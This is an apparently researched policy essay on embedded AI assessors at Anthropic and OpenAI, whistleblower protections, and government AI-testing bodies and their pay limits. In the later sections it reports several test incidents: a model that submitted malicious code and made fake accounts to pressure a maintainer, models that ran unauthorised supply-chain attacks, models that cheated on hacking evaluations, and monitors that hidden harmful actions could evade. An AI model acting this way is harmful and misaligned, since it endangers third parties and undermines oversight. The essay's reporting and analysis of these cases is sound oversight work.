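The OpenAI arrangements are pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December.

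Both companies can remove secrets from the reports, but the assessors have won some limits. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and say whether a finding depended on it. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so somebody outside management will read all the evidence. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise.

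OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. But unless the assessor could explain the reason for the delay, readers would find it hard to tell it from one that spared the company embarrassment during a product launch.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing office rumours, but it also means OpenAI may find out what its employees have been telling the assessors.

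Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies it with computing power, equipment and desks. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but it used free tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models.

No American law requires either company to keep its assessors. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. The two organisations plan to run a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled its terms, so OpenAI could still decline.

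Critics think that OpenAI's pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

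Transluce's own announcement supports the critics, because it describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI has therefore not yet kept Altman's promise, although the pilots go much further than testing finished models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative case so far is METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The speed-up matters because people could have much less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour if models help to build their successors. Anthropic's safety framework also treats two years of progress in one year as a warning sign.

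In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

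The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed that the company was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could criticise the wording only because it had seen both versions. A reviewer with only the public report would probably have missed the problem.

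METR then made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

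Part of the estimate came from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

METR could also include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day most employees got access to it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that without these models, someone could still have argued that there had been a single jump in capability and no lasting change in pace.

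METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but someone who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

### What Anthropic withheld

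METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could list these subjects and publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

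Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The second reason is a plausible safety concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But a company protecting its profits would say the same thing, and readers can't judge individual redactions without seeing what was removed. METR kept control of its conclusions, but the redactions prevented it from giving sceptics what they needed to check them.

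Someone with no commercial interest could examine the missing evidence confidentially. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it. Giving a regulator the right to read such reports in full would be more routine.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this. This matters because developers often say they are putting more effort into safety, and the division of computing power is one of the few ways to measure that.

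The review was also slow compared with the research it described. METR published it on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models covered by the August report. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it made about as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in 32.

Still, outside review can find mistakes that a company has missed. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do such research.

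### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal things that a company would not choose to show an assessor, but they risk their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

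The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what their instructions were. A company needs to control information that could help thieves or competitors, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But the dismissals could deter other employees whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Five weeks later OpenAI brought METR and three other assessors into the company. An employee with doubts about a safety test might now hesitate to share those doubts.

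### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 is the main American law that specifically protects AI whistleblowers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

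The law also limits protection to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who manage the employee or have the authority to investigate. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

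SB 53 doesn't protect reports to METR, journalists or campaign groups. Suppose a researcher discovers that OpenAI's monitoring software often misses agents that disobey instructions. If the researcher reasonably thinks this creates a catastrophic danger, SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general but not to METR, even if METR is working on site at OpenAI and understands the problem better. If the danger seems real but not catastrophic, the researcher may have no protection under SB 53.

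Other laws fill some of the gaps. California generally protects employees who report suspected crimes or regulatory violations to the government or their managers, and federal law protects people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A federal statute also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. These protections work best when the company has broken a law. Many dangerous decisions about AI are still legal, so an employee may have something important to report that doesn't violate any law.

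Companies also have financial power over employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the policy after the terms became public. A nonprofit can help by paying for a lawyer before an employee speaks out, but it can't replace a salary or guarantee another job.

### How independent the assessors are

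Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially. METR meets the first condition strictly and the second more loosely. It accepts no cash from developers, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive losing any one company's cooperation.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of those employees. It also accepts free tokens, which could be worth a great deal. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient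 Giving.

The social ties and free tokens are reasonable grounds for concern. The funding evidence is weaker, and Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. METR has also criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice this year, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. But friendship and shared assumptions could still affect which questions an evaluator asks.

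People also move between evaluators and companies. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who had no such conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are useful, but it is hard to ban these moves in a field with few experts.

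Some of the other assessors have more obvious commercial interests. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that helps its own clients use Claude. Either firm may do excellent work, but it could lose more than its assessment fee if it wrote a critical report.

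The main problem is that the companies choose their assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, for reasons of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards of independence for those auditors, and a public board inspects the ones that audit listed companies. No comparable body inspects AI assessors. The assignment system that Anthropic proposed in June would help, because being lenient would then do little to help an assessor win its next contract.

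### Whether there are enough auditors

The six signatories of the Joint Commitment can probably meet the 31 December deadline that Stan reported, since they only need to sign a contract with an auditor. Doing thorough audits will be much harder.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, for one question at one company. At that rate, separate assessments of biological risk, hacking, alignment and automated research at each of the six companies twice a year would mean 48 assessments and about 1,340 person-weeks, or roughly 29 people working full time. METR had about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges, and many of them do other things. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take more than three times as much labour as METR's assessment did, so 29 could easily be too low.

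Donations can pay for more staff, but new assessors need experience with frontier models, and most people who have it work for the developers. Assessment organisations also need expensive security, because holding several companies' secrets makes them attractive targets. In March attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it has since spent more on security (METR, 2026).

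A lack of standards may be a more serious problem than the shortage of people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on those tests.

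Auditors can already check narrow claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or fixed a known security flaw. Audits could start with these claims while researchers work on harder questions. The danger is that a company will present a clean report on its procedures as proof that its models are safe.

### A voice when others write the rules

Civil society groups can also influence what auditors later check. The EU AI Office asked independent experts to write the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

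Participants did not have equal influence. Developers had separate workshops with the experts, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave large companies privileged access. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional, and it stayed off the compulsory list despite objections from rights groups. Developers had information that the experts needed, so some extra meetings were reasonable. But large companies can also afford specialists to answer every draft, while a small charity may have one person covering several laws.

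Campaigners also disagree about priorities. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters on AI oversight from this year:

| Letter | Who signed | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Competition is driving development too fast, and the US government should help buy time |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | More than 200 evaluators, academics and campaigners | Evaluators need fixed conditions for credible work |
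| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | 141 academics, officials, campaigners and company staff | Evaluations should follow shared standards so that countries can compare them |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | 84 academics, groups and experts, mostly from outside Europe and North America | The race is worsening inequality, and affected people need a say |

All four letters support independent oversight, and three call for shared standards. But few people signed more than one, which Pielemeier sees as a sign of poor coordination. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helped organise the human rights letter, and so isn't a neutral judge. Still, the differences between the letters matter in practice. An evaluator who follows the September letter will ask for better access to models, which does little for people who want a say in whether and how companies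 deploy them. Officials who consult only technical evaluators could easily overlook those people.

### Whether these groups can replace a regulator

The case for relying on outside groups is stronger than it was a year ago. METR gained access to Anthropic without any new law, while Congress is still debating whether to write one. Its staff understood the evidence well enough to challenge Anthropic's account of its own research, and they published the challenge. Private assessors can also change their methods quickly, and a president who dislikes their findings can't fire them.

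Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and considers Amodei's comparison with bank examiners badly misleading. A bank can't opt out of an examination, hide documents from the examiner or cancel a check halfway through. Anthropic could do all three with METR, and its redactions and the abandoned check show that it did some of them.

Gyges goes too far in saying that METR can't be a meaningful check. The public learned in November that Anthropic was probably moving about twice as fast as before, and that its August report had made this harder to see. This was useful information, but METR got it from a company that had volunteered for scrutiny, and developers have more reason to refuse the more they have to hide. Even at a cooperative company, an assessor who discovers a serious danger can only publish a warning and hope that managers, customers or officials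 act on it.

A law could keep the assessors' expertise and remove much of this weakness. It could require every frontier developer to admit qualified assessors, protect employees who speak to them, and send the unredacted reports to a public agency. METR wrote in its November assessment that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. Such a law would give METR much less reason to worry about losing access.

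## What governments can test and judge for themselves

If a law sent METR's unredacted reports to a public agency, the agency would need staff who could understand them. For example, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models depended on which models METR counted and how it combined their scores. An official who didn't understand why those choices changed the estimate would have to trust whoever explained it most confidently.

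Governments need technical capacity to oversee AI companies, even when private auditors run most of the tests. This means having the staff, computing power, access and money to test models and judge companies' evidence. Without it, officials can't tell a competent auditor from a lenient one, or notice when auditors have asked the wrong question.

Aviation shows the risk of having manufacturers' own employees do much of the official checking. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, an international review concluded in 2019 that the Federal Aviation Administration had known too little about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently.

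### Four tasks and what they take

| Task | Staff | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | A few people who have trained large models | Little | Companies' training records and test results |
| Running tests | Engineers, and specialists such as virologists and hackers, some with security clearances | A great deal | Models before release, with safeguards off |
| Judging a company's safety evidence | Researchers who could have run the company's tests themselves | Enough to repeat the most important tests | Internal documents, raw results and interviews |
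| Investigating incidents | Security investigators, and researchers who study how models behave | Enough to replay the incident | Complete logs and the exact version of the model |

A threshold based on computing power can go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. California's threshold would no longer cover new models of that ability within a year, and the EU's lower one would no longer cover them in the third year. Officials could lower the threshold, but lowering it too far would cover many harmless models. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, says in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that setting such thresholds takes people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model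 training and deployment".

Thresholds based on capability need the same expertise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found this year that an AI agent's measured ability changes with the amount of computing power it is allowed to use during a test. AISI therefore thinks evaluators need to take that limit into account. A law that covered any model able to break into a simulated company network would have to specify how much computing power the model could use in the attempt.

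This also makes tests expensive. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, testers run each one ten times, and each run uses $50 of computing power. One round costs $50,000. If the testers raise the limit tenfold, a round could cost $500,000, and they may want several rounds for every new model. UK AISI has released a tool that saves money by stopping a test once its result is precise enough.

Only a government has the information needed to judge some test results. American law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone writes it down. A private tester without a clearance can ask a model for a bomb design but can't lawfully look up whether it would work. Weapons scientists at the Department of Energy can check, but they need to run the model on secure computers because their questions would reveal secrets.

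Judging a company's evidence takes different skills. A developer might tell officials that its monitoring software catches 99% of the harmful actions its AI agents attempt. If the agents attempt 100 a day, one gets through. But the developer may have measured this only on kinds of misbehaviour it already knew about. If a skilled team finds ways to hide harmful actions so that the software catches only 80%, 20 get through. UK AISI has a team that attacks frontier companies' internal monitors to find this sort of weakness. AISI staff also found models cheating in all of their own evaluations of hacking ability, so a reviewer who reads only the scores can easily misjudge how a model earned them.

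UK AISI also had to investigate an incident it had caused. In July, during one of its hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), its researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So clearer instructions about the target would probably not have been enough. The researchers could learn this only because they had the logs, the model and the test environment. UK AISI also changed its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*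 (2026).

American investigators would mostly have to ask a company for such material. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends that developers keep evidence, notify the government and share information publicly, but all ten of its practices are voluntary. Its definition of an incident is broader than California's. It covers an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside, so it would cover the Hugging Face break-in.

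### Three public bodies

The main American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until this autumn. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In six months, METR raised commitments worth about seven times CAISSI's annual budget.

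UK AISI started in 2023 with £100 million. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* reports a further £240 million. Spread over four years, that would be £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million, which fits the Associated Press's comparison. The institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. The 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, its parent department, puts the number of technical staff at more than 100.

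The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can punish a developer. Under the EU AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more that year.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
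|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | €46.5 million (2025 figure, not necessarily for one year) |
| Staff | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description | About 250 in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff by 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, including 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
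| Access to unreleased models | By agreement, often with safeguards reduced or removed | By agreement | Uncertain, because the Act excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market |
| Publication | Since June, guidance and assessments of Chinese models | Regular reports on named models, including American ones | Guidance for developers; the Act protects companies' confidential information |

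The staff totals probably understate the UK's lead over the EU in people who can evaluate a frontier model, which is the better comparison. Almost everyone at UK AISI deals with advanced AI in some way, while the EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities and many of its staff never work on frontier models.

The EU AI Office and UK AISI also have different powers. The EU AI Office can act against a model that is already on sale in Europe, but its power over models that a developer uses only internally is less clear. UK AISI can't demand anything from developers, but they have let it test models that European officials may have had no clear right to see.

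### CAISSI's year

CAISI has had three heads since April. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and no public explanation followed. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also served as acting head since then.

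Government testing appeared to be going well in the spring. In May, CAISI announced agreements that let it examine new models before and after release. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Reports emerged in June that CAISI, the federal AI-testing unit, had to stop publishing its findings. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a second-hand account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the order. It also describes a shift towards a classified process run by national-security agencies. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross about the reports, and Budd's office called for publication to resume.

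CAISSI still publishes some of its work, but the public no longer gets a regular account of what it finds in new American models. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it has since covered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and, jointly with UK AISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also helped to write the October guidance on incidents. In November it released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comments on it.

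The Standing describes CAISI's 40 evaluations as published, but NIST's list of CAISI's publications contains only a handful of model evaluations, so most of the 40 were probably never published.

CAISI has good reasons to keep some details secret, since they could help attackers or let developers train a model on the test questions. But testers can usually publish their main conclusion without revealing the method. CAISI also still publishes assessments of Chinese models, so the danger of publishing can't be the only reason for withholding results. Another possible reason is that American developers supplied their models on condition of confidentiality.

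Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were asked this autumn to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

CAISSI has $10 million and no permanent director, so it has little influence to lose, and a president who takes an interest could get it better access to models within weeks. But more money wouldn't make its findings more credible if officials who want American companies to win could suppress them. The informality is also a problem, because nobody outside can tell who sees a result first or who asked for a change. CAISSI's official duties conflict too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,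 it evaluates the risks of American models and also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An alarming report on an American model would serve the first duty but make the second harder.

The best evidence that CAISSI had kept its independence would be an unwelcome finding about a large American company, published soon after the test. No such finding has appeared so far, but that doesn't prove interference, since the June order would also explain it.

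The new Super Intelligence Force is unlikely to replace CAISSI's technical work. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Its main assignment is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around early February.

### Money and legal protection for CAISSI

Politicians in both parties and some of the companies want CAISI to have more resources. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even that would be small compared with the cost of training one frontier model. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that expanding CAISI would cost up to $84 million. That includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations, which is more than CAISI's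 entire current budget.

CAISI depends heavily on the Commerce Secretary, who renamed and reorganised it in 2025 without a new law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would help protect it from political influence and a hostile administration, and that the stability might attract better staff.

How well the testing body was protected would depend on the specific rules. A fixed term for its director may offer little protection when the president can dismiss even the heads of independent agencies. A duty to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days would be harder to evade quietly. Officials could still withhold dangerous details, but they would have to say so, as METR does when Anthropic redacts its reports.

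### What UK AISI achieves without regulatory power

UK AISI is the strongest evidence that a government can do leading technical work on frontier models. It has tested more than 30 of them, and evaluators in other countries use Inspect, its free testing software. AISI's *Careers* page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The institute also works with Britain's defence laboratory and National Cyber Security Centre, so it can draw on secret knowledge that private evaluators lack.

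In September, the day before the White House signing, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been released a few weeks earlier. Researchers gave the model work to do in simulated environments and watched whether it would attempt an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A simulation can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, and a model may behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested. Still, the evaluation gave customers important information about a named product from a body that doesn't sell AI.

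Developers also give UK AISI early access to models. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has told Parliament that UK AISI's tests have found many vulnerabilities in models.

All of this depends on companies' consent. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the tests as a "voluntary collaboration". If a developer refused, UK AISI could buy access after release like any other customer, but the safeguards would be on and it would be too late to prevent harm from the release. UK AISI also can't order a company to fix problems found in testing or to delay a launch.

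UK AISI says developers keep cooperating because its evaluations are rigorous. That is plausible, since developers get expert testing and some public credit without paying for it. A developer that expects a bad result has less incentive to cooperate. The institute could also be tempted to soften its reports because it depends on developers for access, though its report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't look soft.

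A company's consent may not always be enough for a foreign government to test its models. In June, American export controls barred foreign nationals from access to Mythos and Fable, and another such order could shut out British testers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a separate regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm. It considers UK AISI's technical capacity world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Keeping testing separate from regulation has some advantages. Engineers may speak more freely to researchers than to someone who can fine their employer, and a regulator could reserve its powers for when cooperation failed. The government also planned to make UK AISI an arm's-length body,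 which would give its findings some independence from ministers.

### Whether capacity or law should come first

Some people think a government should build expertise before it regulates, because officials who can't judge a model will write bad rules. Others reply that governments rarely pay for expertise they have no legal duty to use. Britain started with expertise and the EU with regulation, so comparing them gives a rough test of the two views.

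Britain built the capacity to test AI first and had a strong institute within two years, but legislation hasn't followed. In July 2025 a minister, Clark, told Parliament that the government would bring forward AI legislation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Thirteen months later Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a legal requirement for testing (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). By September the government was still only "exploring" targeted action on national-security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The institute's success may have made a law seem less urgent.

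The EU passed its law first, and the AI Act gave the EU AI Office tasks, deadlines and a strong case for funding. But in the autumn of 2025, after the rules for general-purpose models had taken effect, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people, more than the whole office employed.

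The European case supports the claim that legal duties bring budgets and posts, but gives much less support to the claim that they bring the right people, at least quickly. The British case shows that a government can find those people without regulating anyone, so it doesn't have to wait for a law to build capacity. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially as UK AISI could pay more and hire more foreigners than the EU AI Office.

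CAISI's experience is a further argument for a statute. It had agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, but a few officials could still stop most of the public from seeing what it found. The EU AI Office has struggled to hire, but officials can't simply drop its work, because the EU AI Act requires somebody to enforce its rules.

Some powers also need more expertise than others. A small team can run a system in which developers must report incidents, keep their logs and admit government testers, and the evidence this produces helps the team improve. The power to block a model needs far more expertise, because mistakes in using it can do so much harm. The EU waited a year after developers' duties began before letting the Commission fine them, which gave its AI Office time to recruit. Congress could do something similar by giving CAISI access to models and incident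 logs at once, but delaying any power to block a release until it had enough technical staff to use that power well. A reasonable first target would be about a hundred technical staff, as at UK AISI.

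## How pay and hiring rules limit government expertise

CAISSI would struggle to recruit even a hundred technical staff. American law limits what a federal agency can pay them, and frontier developers want the same people.

### What governments and developers pay

Most federal specialists are on the General Schedule pay scale. Its maximum salary in 2026 is $197,200, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Bonuses can bring the total to $253,100. A separate scale for senior scientific posts goes up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

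The pay limit mainly affects experienced staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, lists the same salary, $197,200, for the three highest steps of the top grade, so an employee who reaches the first of these steps gets no raise for the next two.

The UK AI Security Institute recruited in London this September for a team that attacks the safeguards of frontier models. According to its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $87,000 to $193,000. According to Transformer, the EU AI Office offered $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, though its staff pay very little tax.

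Anthropic has advertised salaries of $320,000 to $850,000 for researchers who do similar work, and its staff also receive shares. The company spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per worker a month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the same company filing, attributes $1.1 billion of this to share awards. Averaged across 5,300 employees, that comes to about $830,000 a year each in shares and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. The quarter wasn't unusual, since personnel expenses for the first half of the year were $3.152 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

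| Employer | Yearly salary for technical staff | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| US agency, General Schedule | Up to $197,200 | Bonuses, up to a total of $253,100 |
| US agency, senior scientific posts | $151,661 to $228,000 | Bonuses, within limits |
| UK AISI | About $87,000 to $193,000 | Employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary |
| EU AI Office (2025) | $55,000 to $120,000 | Very low tax |
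| Anthropic, similar research jobs | $320,000 to $850,000 | Shares, which cost the company about $830,000 per employee across all jobs |

The Anthropic average includes sales and office staff, and a few huge awards could raise it well above what a typical employee gets. The cost of a share award in a company's accounts can also differ greatly from what the employee eventually makes. The median for software engineers at AI companies is a better guide to typical pay. It is over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026). The institute, a think tank close to President Trump, took the figure from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees. The institute also mentions a reported Meta offer of up to $1.5 billion, but such offers go to very few people and are of little use in estimating what a government needs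 to pay a good evaluator.

The General Schedule's maximum salary is about 60% of the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for those research jobs. Shares, which a government can't offer, make the gap much larger. Anthropic spent only 15% of its revenue on personnel in the first nine months of 2026 and could easily pay more, so governments can't outbid it and have to find people who will accept less.

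### Barriers other than pay

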